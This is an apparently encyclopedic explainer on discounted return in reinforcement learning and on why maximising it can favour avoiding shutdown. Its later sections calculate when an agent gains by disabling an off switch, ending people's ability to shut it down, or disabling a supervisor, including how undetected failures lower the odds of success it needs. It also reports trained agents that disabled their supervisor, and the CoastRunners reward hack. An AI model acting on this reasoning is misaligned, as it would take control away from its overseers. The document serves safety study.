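# Why maximising expected discounted return favours long-lasting reward, avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources

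## Reward, return and discounting in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program or a robot's control software, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives at each step. Designers choose the rule that produces this number so that the behaviour they want earns high rewards. The usual objective is the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counted for less.

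When an agent maximises the sum of its rewards over time, a modest reward that keeps arriving can total more than a large one that stops. Anything that keeps the reward arriving, such as a charged battery or an off switch that nobody presses, then becomes valuable as a means. AI safety researchers have debated this consequence since the late 2000s. How far it holds depends on how steeply the sum discounts future rewards, what reward the agent receives once it is off, and whether trained systems really maximise the sum.

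### States, actions and rewards

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. Sutton and Barto (2018) describe it in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of a widely used textbook. It consists of states (the situations the agent can be in), actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state and reward. At each time step, the agent observes the current state and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. The process is called "Markov" because the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include any information about the past that still matters.

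One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans and has to watch its battery. A cleaning robot with an off switch makes a convenient variation. It has three states: charged, low and off. It earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends cleaning and 0 otherwise. If it cleans on a low battery, there is an even chance that the battery runs flat, which trips the switch, and nobody ever turns the robot back on. (A person could also press the switch. Suppose for now that nobody does.)

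| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charged | Clean | 1 | Low |
| Low | Clean | 1 | Low or off, with probability ½ each |
| Low | Recharge | 0 | Charged |
| Off | Any | 0 | Off |

A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or a fixed probability for each possible action. The robot has a real choice only when its battery is low, so two non-random policies are enough here. Under one, the robot recharges when the battery is low, and under the other it carries on cleaning.

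Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis is the claim that any goal or purpose can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal, the reward. They offer it without proof, as an informal idea that has proved useful. They also treat the computation of reward as part of the environment, even when it physically happens inside a robot's casing, because that computation defines the agent's task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will.

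### Return and the discount factor

The return is the quantity that the agent is supposed to make large. Number the rewards that follow a decision r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The return is then

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

where γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. (Sutton and Barto call it the discount rate.) Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps later adds about 0.35 to the return.

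They discount more for mathematical convenience than because of any view about impatience. Without discounting, an agent that receives 1 at every step forever and an agent that receives 2 both have an infinite total, so comparing totals cannot show which does better. With γ below 1 and rewards that stay within fixed bounds, the total is always finite.

For a constant reward r it is also easy to work out. Write the series as G = r + γr + γ²r + …. Everything after the first term is γ times the whole series again, so G = r + γG. Collecting terms gives G(1 − γ) = r, and therefore

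G = r/(1 − γ).

The numbers below show the value of a reward of 1 at every step and the weight each discount factor puts on a single later reward.

| γ | Return from a reward of 1 per step | Weight on a reward 10 steps later | Weight on a reward 100 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

An agent with γ = 0 maximises only the next reward, and Sutton and Barto call it "myopic". A myopic agent would still maximise return at any discount factor if its actions affected only the immediate reward. But actions generally affect later rewards too, and taking the largest reward now can cut off access to them.

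The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is also a rough measure of how far ahead the agent looks, known as the effective horizon. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 1,000 steps for γ = 0.999. The measure is rough because there is no cutoff at the horizon. The first n steps carry a share 1 − γⁿ of the total weight, which is about 63 per cent when n equals the effective horizon (a little more for γ = 0.9), so over a third of the return from a steady reward comes from later steps. Weights do shrink quickly beyond the horizon. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away is multiplied by about 0.00004, so only an enormous one could affect a decision.

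The discount factor sets an agent's horizon in steps, so we also need to know how long a step lasts to judge whether the agent is short-sighted. A step in a Markov decision process need not be a fixed interval and can be a motor command or a whole stage of a project. An agent with γ = 0.999 looks about 17 minutes ahead if it acts once a second, and nearly three years ahead if it acts once a day.

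### Episodes, continuing tasks and terminal states

Some tasks come in separate runs, such as games of chess or trips through a maze. Sutton and Barto call these episodic tasks. Each episode ends in a terminal state, after which the environment resets and a new episode begins, independently of how the last one went. Continuing tasks, such as controlling an industrial process or operating a robot with a long working life, have no natural end. Episodic tasks don't need discounting if every episode is sure to end. For continuing tasks, the discounted sum is the usual choice.

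The same problem can often be framed as either an episodic or a continuing task. In pole-balancing, the agent pushes a cart back and forth to keep a hinged pole upright. An episodic version might give a reward of +1 for every step before the pole falls, so the undiscounted return is the number of steps survived. A continuing version might give −1 at each fall and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, a first penalty on the tenth step lowers the return by about 0.39, while a first penalty on the fiftieth lowers it by less than 0.01. Although the continuing version gives no positive reward for keeping the pole up, the return in both versions is highest when the pole stays up as long as possible.

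The same notation covers both episodic and continuing tasks. Sutton and Barto treat the end of an episode as entry into an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and always yields a reward of 0. An episode with rewards of 1, 1 and 1 becomes the endless sequence 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, …, and its return is the same whether we sum the first three rewards or the whole sequence.

The "off" state in the table has exactly this form, which is the usual way to model shutdown. Once off, the agent can't leave that state and receives zero reward from then on. But a terminal state doesn't have to give zero reward. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines a terminal state only as one in which every action leads back to the same state, and that state can carry any reward. Setting the reward to zero is therefore a substantive assumption about the reward function.

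### What it means for an agent to prefer something

Because the model involves chance, a policy usually determines only the average return, called the expected return. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return for an agent that starts in that state and follows that policy.

For the cleaning robot the values take a few lines. Let C be the value of being charged and L the value of being low. Under the policy that recharges, the robot earns 1 and moves to low, then earns 0 and moves back to charged:

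C = 1 + γL and L = 0 + γC, which together give L = γ/(1 − γ²).

Under the policy that keeps cleaning, a robot in the low state earns 1 and then has an even chance of still being in that state or of being off, where the value is 0:

L = 1 + γ(½L + ½ × 0), which gives L = 1/(1 − γ/2).

From the low state, the first policy, which recharges, is worth about 4.74 at γ = 0.9, and the second, which cleans, is worth about 1.82. At γ = 0, recharging is worth 0 and cleaning is worth 1. The two policies are worth the same at γ ≈ 0.73.

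The robot at γ = 0.9 "prefers" recharging only in the sense that the policy which recharges has the higher expected return. Sutton and Barto also rank policies by expected return, counting one policy as at least as good as another if its expected return is at least as high from every state. An optimal policy is at least as good as all the others, and every finite Markov decision process has one. Ranking policies this way doesn't imply that the robot has feelings or fears death, and it doesn't require a drive to survive separate from the pursuit of reward. The designer of the cleaning robot put nothing in the table about staying on. Recharging gives an immediate reward of 0, and its whole value of 4.74 comes from the cleaning it makes possible later.

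The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point about machines in general in Scientific American. He argues that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its off switch because it cannot fetch coffee once it is switched off, even though nobody gave it a wish to live. "Wish" and "incentive" are shorthand here for the comparison of expected returns.

Sutton and Barto say that learning rarely reaches an optimal policy, since even backgammon, with about 10²⁰ states, is far too large to solve exactly. Training produces an approximation, so theorems about optimal policies don't automatically apply to trained systems.

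### The instrumental convergence thesis

The idea that very different goals lead to the same means is older than its treatment in terms of reward and return. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless the designers explicitly counteract them. The drives listed in his abstract include self-protection, acquiring resources and using them efficiently. His standard example is a chess robot. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), he reasons that the robot wins no games in a future where somebody has unplugged it. That future has very low utility (the number an agent assigns to an outcome), so a robot that maximises expected utility acquires the subgoal of not being unplugged.

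Chess also shows that it is ordinary for an agent to pursue things it isn't directly rewarded for. Sutton and Barto recommend rewarding a chess program with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, including capturing pieces, because a program rewarded for captures might find a way to take pieces but lose the game. A good program captures pieces anyway, because captures help it win. Omohundro claims that staying switched on helps it win in the same way.

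Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the thesis and worded it more cautiously. He writes that some instrumental values would raise the chances of an agent's goal being realised across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His argument for self-preservation assumes that the agent has a final goal that extends some way into the future. If the agent still exists then, it can often act to make the goal more likely to be realised, which gives it a reason now to try to survive. He argues that agents also have a reason to acquire resources, because matter, energy and computing power can serve almost any goal, given the technology to use them.

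Bostrom was wary of the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. He points out that most people file a tax return, but nobody says they have a drive to do it. He also notes that software able to copy itself may have little instrumental reason to protect any one copy, as long as something keeps pursuing the goal.

Restating these claims in terms of return makes it possible to check them. A final goal becomes a reward function, and "raises the chances of the goal being realised" becomes "raises expected return". "A wide range of final goals" becomes a claim about how many reward functions give the same result, which a single example, such as a chess robot or a cleaning robot, cannot settle. This translation covers only goals that a sum of rewards can express, so it is narrower than what Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind.

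The discount factor makes explicit how much an agent must value future reward for the thesis to hold, which short versions of the thesis leave vague. Bostrom says the goal must extend "some way" into the future, and he acknowledges in a footnote that an agent that discounts very steeply may choose not to invest in new technology. For the cleaning robot, we can calculate whether a given γ is high enough. At γ = 0.5, with the same table and reward for cleaning, the better policy is to keep cleaning on a low battery until the robot shuts down for good.

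## How return weighs the size of reward against its duration

When the cleaning robot's battery was low, cleaning gave more reward per step, but recharging let the robot keep receiving reward. This trade-off between the size of a reward and its duration is easier to study when the reward stays constant while it lasts, because a short formula then gives the return.

### A reward that stops

Suppose an agent receives r at each of the next T steps and nothing afterwards. If the reward never stopped, the return would be r/(1 − γ). The part that goes missing is the same endless stream starting T steps later, which is worth γᵀ × r/(1 − γ). Subtracting one from the other gives

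G = r(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

A reward of r at each of T steps gives a return of r(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0 this equals r, however long the reward lasts. As γ approaches 1, it approaches rT, the size of the reward times its duration. Duration matters because the return adds up the rewards, but discounting limits how much it matters. Extending the run by one step adds γᵀr, which shrinks as T grows, and the return never exceeds r/(1 − γ), however long the run.

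Now compare a large reward R that lasts T steps with a smaller reward r that never stops. Both returns have 1 − γ in the denominator, so it cancels, and the lasting reward is better whenever

r > R(1 − γᵀ).

Option A gives the agent a reward of 10 per step for 5 steps, after which the agent is off and receives 0. Option B gives it a reward of 1 per step forever.

| γ | Return from A | Return from B | Better option |
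|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.4 | 2 | A |
| 0.9 | 41.0 | 10 | A |
| 0.99 | 49.0 | 100 | B |
| 0.999 | 49.9 | 1,000 | B |

A's return barely changes in the lower half of the table because five rewards of 10 cannot total more than 50. B's return grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The two returns are equal when 1 = 10(1 − γ⁵), so γ⁵ = 0.9 and γ ≈ 0.979. That corresponds to an effective horizon of about 48 steps, close to the 50 steps B needs to accumulate the reward A gives in five.

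A reward that lasts T steps gives a higher return than one that lasts forever only if it is more than 1/(1 − γᵀ) times as large per step.

| How long the larger reward lasts | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| 5 steps | 2.4 times | 20 times | 200 times |
| 50 steps | 1.005 times | 2.5 times | 20 times |

For a reward that comes only once, the exchange rate equals the effective horizon. The bottom left entry is close to 1 because, at γ = 0.9, the first 50 steps account for 99.5 per cent of the value of an endless reward. An agent with that discount factor would give up all reward after step 50 in return for a one per cent increase in reward up to that point.

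Even a patient agent favours smaller rewards only when they last long enough to add up to more than the larger ones. If B gave 1 per step for only 40 steps, its rewards would total 40 against A's 50, and A would be better at every discount factor, since discounting reduces B's later rewards more than A's earlier ones.

### Where the preference flips

A has the higher return when γ is below 0.979, and B does when γ is above it. So a lower γ weakens the preference for long-lasting reward, at least when each option gives a constant positive reward while it lasts.

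When rewards vary, the preference can flip back as γ rises. In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) give an example in which one action yields 1 immediately and then nothing, while another yields 0, then 6, then −8, then nothing, for a return of 6γ − 8γ². The immediate 1 is better when γ is below ¼, the delayed rewards are better between ¼ and ½, and the immediate 1 is better again above ½. A moderately patient agent waits for the 6, but a more patient one gives enough weight to the later loss to choose the option whose rewards end soonest. Greater patience therefore doesn't always make an agent prefer to keep going. Grand-Clément and Petrik also prove that the better of two policies can alternate over any number of ranges of γ.

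A problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many flips. The set of optimal policies is the same for every γ above the last flip. Grand-Clément and Petrik call this threshold the Blackwell discount factor, after David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that some policy stays optimal for every γ close enough to 1. The threshold for the choice between A and B is 0.979.

The threshold is much harder to find in a problem of realistic size. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) points out that common learning algorithms find different policies depending on the discount factor, and that the critical value depends on the problem and can't be known in advance. Grand-Clément and Petrik later derived a general upper bound on the threshold from the number of states, the size of the rewards and the precision of the probabilities. The bound is extremely loose.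 For the choice between A and B, written as a problem with seven states, it guarantees only that the threshold lies below a number within 10⁻⁹² of 1.

Engineers often choose γ for reasons unrelated to how much the future should matter. Grand-Clément and Petrik mention applications that use it purely as a technical setting, such as to reduce noise in estimates of how to improve a policy. Dewanto and Gallagher's *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) shows a learning algorithm converging more slowly at higher γ and settling on worse long-run policies at lower γ. An agent may therefore end up on A's side of the threshold or B's as a by-product of an attempt to make training faster or more stable.

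### Five ways to score the same rewards

People sometimes say that a reinforcement learner "maximises reward", which could mean several things. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small environment in which the sum, the mean and the maximum of the same rewards favour different policies. The table below scores A and B by five criteria. Its last column keeps the size of the reward at 1 and changes only how long it lasts.

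| Criterion | A | B | Better option | Reward of 1 for 5 steps, 50 steps, forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest single reward | 10 | 1 | A | 1, 1, 1 |
| Next reward only (γ = 0) | 10 | 1 | A | 1, 1, 1 |
| Discounted return (γ = 0.99) | 49 | 100 | B | 4.9, 39.5, 100 |
| Long-run average, counting zeros after shutdown | 0 | 1 | B | 0, 0, 1 |
| Average per step while running | 10 | 1 | A | 1, 1, 1 |

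Three of the criteria give the same score in the last column whatever the duration, but only because the reward there is constant.

An alternative to maximising return is to maximise the highest single reward. *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues, 2020) proposes this for problems such as drug discovery, where the goal is to find one excellent molecule, and a high total over all the molecules tried is of no use. If rewards fluctuate, a longer run gives more chances of a high one. The expected highest value is ½ for one random draw between 0 and 1, ⅔ for two draws and ⅚ for five. This criterion can therefore favour running longer, but only while there is a higher reward left to find. *To the Max* (2024) makes the related point that the best decision depends on the highest reward the agent has already collected, as well as on its current state,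 because a reward below that level adds nothing.

An agent that counts only the next reward ignores duration because it ignores everything that happens later. It would prefer a reward of 10 now followed by a hundred steps at −10 to a steady 9 per step. It is therefore a poor model of an agent that cares about the size of reward but not how long it lasts.

The long-run average is the sum of the first n rewards divided by n, as n grows without limit. A's rewards total 50, so its average is 0, because 50/n shrinks to 0. Grand-Clément and Petrik write that this average "ignores any return gathered in finite time". Five steps at 10 and five million steps at 10 both score 0, so duration counts only if it is infinite. Dewanto and Gallagher observe that when a task is sure to end in a terminal state with zero reward, every policy scores 0, so the criterion can't be used to choose between them.

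Multiplying a discounted return by 1 − γ turns it into a weighted average of the rewards, with weights that add up to 1. As γ approaches 1, this weighted average approaches the average described above. For A it is 10(1 − γ⁵), which falls towards 0 as γ approaches 1, and for B it is always 1. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tests algorithms that maximise discounted return but scores them by average reward, on the grounds that using a discount factor close to 1 approximately solves the average-reward problem.

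The average per step while running is the total reward divided by the number of steps before shutdown, so A scores 10. Tang and colleagues define the mean this way, because their list of rewards ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, whereas the standard formulation continues it with zeros. Both this quantity and the long-run average can be called "average reward", but they rank A and B in opposite orders. If we are told that an agent "maximises average reward", we can't tell much about its preference for staying on until we know whether the zeros count.

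Huang (2020), in *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proves a simple relation between this kind of average and the undiscounted return. If a task runs in repeated episodes of finite average length, then

expected total reward per episode = average reward per step × expected number of steps per episode.

For A, that is 10 × 5 = 50. Unlike the average, the total includes duration as a factor, so an agent can raise its total by making the episode longer, even if it never finds a step with a higher reward.

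Huang warns against treating episode length as a constant during training, because it can change by orders of magnitude. Episodes get longer in Cart-Pole, a pole-balancing task, and in Huang's own experiment with Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, the average episode became seven times longer. Reinforcement learning doesn't always lengthen episodes, however. They get shorter in Mountain-Car, in which a car has to climb out of a valley. The usual version gives the agent a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the top, so shorter episodes have a higher return.

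The average while running can favour stopping early. A run with rewards of 10 and then 9 averages 9.5, so an agent that could end the run after the first step would score higher by doing so. But if later rewards are the same size on average as earlier ones, extending the run by a fixed number of steps leaves the expected score unchanged. The average while running is the only one of the five criteria that covers the whole run but does not depend on its length once the average size of reward is fixed.

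### When reward has a ceiling

An agent that maximises discounted return can usually increase that return either by finding a larger reward or by making a reward last longer. A ceiling on reward limits the gain from finding a larger one.

Let r_max be the highest reward any step can pay, and suppose the agent already receives it at every step. Suppose also that it receives 0 once it is off. If Pₜ is the probability that it is still running after t steps, its expected return is

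G = r_max(P₀ + γP₁ + γ²P₂ + γ³P₃ + …).

The ceiling fixes r_max and the designer has fixed γ, so an agent that already receives the best possible reward can increase its expected return only by improving its chance of still running at some later step. Shutdown risk therefore matters even to this agent, and it would also matter to an agent that could set its own reward to the maximum.

The ceiling also limits how far a larger reward can make up for a shorter duration. Without it, a large enough reward always could. If the reward per step cannot exceed 10 and γ is 0.99, the best possible five-step run has a return of about 49. Any reward above about 0.49 per step that lasts forever has a higher return.

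However, the argument shows only the direction of the preference, which may be very weak. Dewanto and Gallagher give a bound that limits its strength: rewards from step τ onwards can add at most γ^τ × r_max/(1 − γ) to the return. With γ = 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, receiving the maximum forever is worth 100, and less than 0.7 of that comes after the first 500 steps. The agent would still choose to run past step 500 if it lost no reward by doing so, but it wouldn't give up a single reward of 1 now to guarantee running forever after that. At γ = 0.999, the same endless run is worth 1,000, and about 606 of that comes after the first 500 steps, so the agent would give up a lot of immediate reward to secure it.

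The result also depends on adding rewards up. If only the highest single reward counted, an agent that had received r_max once would have nothing left to gain, however long it ran. With the discounted sum, an agent already receiving r_max at each step can increase its return only by making that reward last longer.

### The CoastRunners boat

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes a well-known early case of a trained agent collecting a repeating reward. The agent was trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced.

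The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It steered in a wide circle, timing its movements to hit each target just as it reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored about 20 per cent more on average than human players. OpenAI reports that circling earned a higher score than completing the course normally could, so the agent had not simply missed a higher-scoring way to finish.

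DeepMind (2020) later used the boat as an example of how extra rewards, added to help an agent learn, can change which policy is optimal. In OpenAI's account, though, the points for targets were the game's own scoring system, not something added to guide the agent towards the finish. DeepMind also described circling as the optimal policy, which goes slightly beyond OpenAI's evidence that circling outscored finishing the course. Another route may score higher still.

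The boat illustrates how an agent can score highly by collecting modest rewards from a source that renews itself. It is weaker evidence that agents favour duration in particular. If every episode had the same time limit, circling could have scored higher just because it earned more points per minute, which is a matter of size. If crossing the finish line ended the episode, circling also let the boat keep earning points. OpenAI's article gives neither the discount factor nor the episode length, so we can't work out how much size and duration each contributed.

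The case also does not show resistance to shutdown. The article describes no off switch and no action that changed the chance of being turned off. The agent kept circling because targets kept appearing in the lagoon, and the experiment did not test how it would have responded to an attempt to stop it.

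## When avoiding shutdown raises expected return

Unlike the CoastRunners boat, some agents can lower their chance of being turned off. Doing so raises expected return when five premises hold:

1. The agent gets more reward by running than by being off.
2. Shutdown is possible.
3. Some available action makes shutdown less likely.
4. That action costs less return than it saves.
5. The agent models all this well enough to act on it.

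An agent that maximises expected return will then take the action. But the argument needs all five premises, and each of them can fail.

### Cases where a premise fails

Suppose a cleaning robot has finished the only floor it is rewarded for cleaning. It now gets 0 whether it is on or off, so it gains nothing by staying on. It also gains nothing if being off gives as much reward per step as cleaning does. If staying on brings only negative rewards and being off gives 0, shutting down gives the higher return. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that an agent may have several goals, including some that conflict with its own survival, such as respecting what people want. To show that such an agent would avoid shutdown, we need to know how it weighs its goals against each other, not just that survival helps with one of them.

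Shutdown may also be impossible within the task. A chess program whose games always run to the end gains nothing from a move that guards against interruption.

Or the risk may be real, but the agent can't affect it. A robot with a shutdown timer it can't influence loses expected return that it can't recover. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, calls the value of a lower risk an "incentive" only where some action that reduces the risk gains more expected return than it gives up, and a "regret" where no such action exists.

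The cleaning robot described earlier shows that the reward lost by avoiding shutdown can outweigh the benefit. At γ = 0.5, recharging when the battery was low would have kept the robot running, but recharging had an expected return of only 0.67, compared with 1.33 for cleaning until the battery ran flat.

Finally, the agent may know nothing about shutdown. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't stop them anyway. However, an agent can satisfy this premise without a concept of shutdown. The cleaning robot could learn to recharge just by finding that cleaning on a low battery is often followed by no reward, but it couldn't learn this way if its battery never ran flat during training.

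Thornley proves a version of the argument that doesn't rely on discounted reward. His agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make a press more likely. If it prefers the future it expects when nobody presses the button, and meets six conditions, it reliably chooses to make a press less likely. Most of the conditions are ordinary requirements of consistent choice, such as transitive preferences. But Thornley also assumes that the agent doesn't mind interfering with the button and that interfering changes only the probability of a press, so the theorem takes for granted that interfering has no drawbacks for the agent. The theorem also implies that an agent that prefers the future in which it is off will try to get the button pressed.

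### The value of running under a constant risk

To find out when the cost is worth paying, we need to know how much the risk costs the agent. Suppose the agent receives r at every step while it runs and 0 once it is off. After each step, it shuts down with probability p. Its expected return V is this step's reward plus the discounted value of being in the same position one step later, which happens with probability 1 − p:

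V = r + γ(1 − p)V, which gives V = r/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

This is the formula for an endless constant reward, with γ(1 − p) in place of γ. A constant risk of shutdown therefore acts like extra discounting. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ because it comes later, and by 1 − p because the agent may be shut down before receiving it. With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the combined factor is 0.9801 and the expected return is 50.25, compared with 100 without the risk.

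Conversely, *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) interprets γ as the probability that an episode continues for another step. On that reading, an agent with γ = 0.99 and no shutdown risk ranks its options the same way as an agent that doesn't discount but has a 1 per cent chance of stopping after each step.

A shutdown risk the agent can't change makes it favour quick rewards. In the earlier choice between 10 per step for 5 steps and 1 per step forever, the lasting reward is worth more if the discount factor is above 0.979. At γ = 0.99, it is still worth slightly more with a shutdown risk of 1 per cent per step. A risk of 2 per cent lowers the combined factor to 0.970, and the 5-step reward is then worth more.

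The difference between the two kinds of discounting is that the designer fixes γ, while p may depend on what the agent does.

### Paying to remove the risk

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, uses this formula to ask when an advanced AI system would gain by ending people's ability to shut it down, which he calls "confrontation". In his model, the agent gives up one step's reward and pays a one-time cost C. The attempt always succeeds, and the agent then receives r at every later step with no risk of shutdown. Its return is

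−C + γr/(1 − γ).

The table compares this with carrying on at risk, for r = 1 and p = 0.01.

| γ | Carry on at risk | Remove the risk, before cost | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1 | None |
| 0.9 | 9.17 | 9 | None |
| 0.99 | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 |
| 0.999 | 90.99 | 999 | 908 |

At γ = 0.99, the agent gains by removing the risk whenever C is below 48.75, or nearly 49 steps' worth of reward. At γ = 0.9, it loses by removing the risk even when C = 0, because being safe from shutdown would add only 0.83 to its expected return, and the attempt uses up a step that would have earned a reward of 1.

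To find the break-even discount factor at C = 0, set the two returns equal:

γ/(1 − γ) = 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

Multiplying out and rearranging gives (1 − γ)² = pγ², so 1 − γ = γ√p and

γ = 1/(1 + √p).

For p = 0.01 this is about 0.909. Saklakov writes the same quantity as (1 − √p)/(1 − p). The corresponding effective horizon is 1 + 1/√p steps. With a risk of 1 in 100 per step, the agent needs a horizon of only 11 steps for removing the risk to be worthwhile. With a risk of 1 in 10,000, it would run for 10,000 steps on average, yet a horizon of 101 steps is enough. The horizon can be this short because, for small risks, the expected loss grows roughly with the square of the horizon. A longer horizon includes more steps, and the agent is less likely to reach the later ones.

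These figures depend on the protection being permanent. At γ = 0.99, escaping the 1 per cent risk for a single step is worth only 0.01 × 0.99 × 50.25, or about half a step's reward, so an agent that could get only one step of protection wouldn't give up a full step's reward for it.

Patience has this effect in Thornley's more general setting too. Another of his theorems shows that the more willing an agent is to give up something now for more later, the more it will sacrifice to influence whether the button is pressed later. His example is an agent whose goal is to discover facts. If it would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, it will also give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. Thornley argues that a useful agent needs this sort of patience, so making agents impatient enough to be safe may also make them less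 useful.

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, finds a similar threshold in a small simulated world. A learning agent earns reward from its own task and a separate reward for serving water to people who sometimes ask for it. A supervising program ends the run if the agent proposes a harmful action, such as letting a request go unanswered. The agent can spend one step disabling the supervisor and then earn r per step from its own task, for a discounted return of γr/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.95, with a request arriving half the time, disabling the supervisor raises expected return if the reward for serving is less than 0.8165 times the reward for its own task.

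Balogh then trained agents with the reward for their own task set at 6 and the reward for serving at 3, well below that ratio. In each version where the supervisor ended the run, all five training runs produced agents that frequently disabled the supervisor. Where the supervisor corrected mistakes instead, the probability of disabling it rounded to zero. Balogh attributes this to the supervisor doing the serving for the agent. An agent has little reason to remove oversight that barely reduces its reward. Balogh computed returns in the water-world trials from an exact model of the world, so the trials don't test whether an agent would discover this by trial and error.

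### Attempts that can fail

Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds, and much of the incentive depends on this. Confrontation might instead succeed with probability q and lead to immediate shutdown if it fails. With γ = 0.99, p = 0.01 and C = 0, the attempt is then worth 99q, while carrying on is worth 50.25. For the attempt to be worth at least as much as carrying on, q must be at least 50.25/99, or about 0.51. A cost of C = 20 raises this threshold to about 0.71.

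The required probability of success is higher when the existing risk of shutdown is low, because an agent that people rarely shut down loses more expected return if the attempt fails. If p is 0.001, the attempt must succeed with probability 0.92. If p is 0.1, then 0.09 is enough. A more patient agent can accept a lower probability of success. At γ = 0.999 and p = 0.01, it gains from an attempt that fails nine times out of ten.

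The consequences of a failed attempt depend on whether anyone detects it and how they respond. The next table again uses γ = 0.99, p = 0.01 and C = 0. "Return after failure" accounts for the step lost to the attempt.

| If the attempt fails | Return after failure | Success probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices, and the risk stays at 1 per cent | 49.25 | 0.02 |
| Somebody notices, and the risk rises to 10 per cent | 8.2 | 0.46 |
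| The agent shuts down at once | 0 | 0.51 |
| The agent shuts down at once and receives a penalty of 50 | −50 | 0.67 |

Detection makes the largest difference here. If failures go unnoticed, the agent loses only a step by trying to avoid shutdown, and a 2 per cent chance of success justifies the attempt. Raising the risk of shutdown to 10 per cent per step after a detected failure deters the agent almost as well as immediate shutdown, because at that risk it would run for only about ten more steps on average.

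### Penalties and finite tasks

A designer could also subtract a penalty from the agent's reward whenever it tries to avoid shutdown. If the penalty always applies, it works like an increase in C. At γ = 0.99, with rewards between 0 and 1, a penalty of 99 is enough to outweigh the gain at any level of risk, since removing the risk can't be worth more than that. At γ = 0.999, the penalty would have to be 999 to give the same guarantee. If the penalty applies only when someone detects the attempt, its effect depends on its expected size. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, a penalty of 99 lowers expected return by only 9.9, far below the 48.75 needed to cancel the gain at p = 0.01.

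If rewards have no upper limit, no fixed penalty can guarantee that an agent will avoid a harmful option. Balogh shows that an agent choosing between serving a person and a harmful alternative will choose the alternative once its reward exceeds the reward for serving plus the penalty. If the reward for serving is 3 and the penalty is 1,000, the agent will choose the harmful alternative when its reward is above 1,003.

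Thornley also warns that training may not instil the penalty the designer intended. An agent trained against particular ways of interfering with a shutdown button might learn to avoid only those, or might learn an aversion too weak to outweigh an unusually large gain. Saklakov sets this problem aside by defining an aligned agent as one whose penalty for confronting people always outweighs the gain. His theorem that aligned agents never confront people therefore follows from the definition, and does not show how to build such an agent.

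In a finite task, the incentive to avoid shutdown weakens as the end approaches, because less reward is left to protect. Suppose the agent doesn't discount, earns 1 per step and has N steps left, with a 1 per cent risk of shutdown after each. Its expected return from carrying on is (1 − 0.99ᴺ)/0.01. If it instead spends one step removing the risk and earns nothing in that step, its return is N − 1. With 100 steps left, these values are 63.4 and 99, so removing the risk is worthwhile if it loses less than 35.6 in further reward. With 14 steps left, they are 13.1 and 13, so removing the risk would slightly lower expected return.

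The timing of the reward matters too. Suppose a robot needs ten more steps to deliver coffee and earns a reward of 1 only on delivery. With the same 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step and no discounting, it has about a 90 per cent chance of delivering the coffee. If it first spends one step removing the risk, it is certain to deliver the coffee, but one step later. Without a deadline, the delay doesn't reduce its return, so even this short task gives it a reason to remove the risk. But it would give up at most about a tenth of the reward to do so.

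### When the risk and the cost change over time

Saklakov concludes that an agent should confront people immediately or never, because in his model waiting only exposes the agent to more risk. He acknowledges in a footnote that the analysis would be more complex if the agent became more capable over time.

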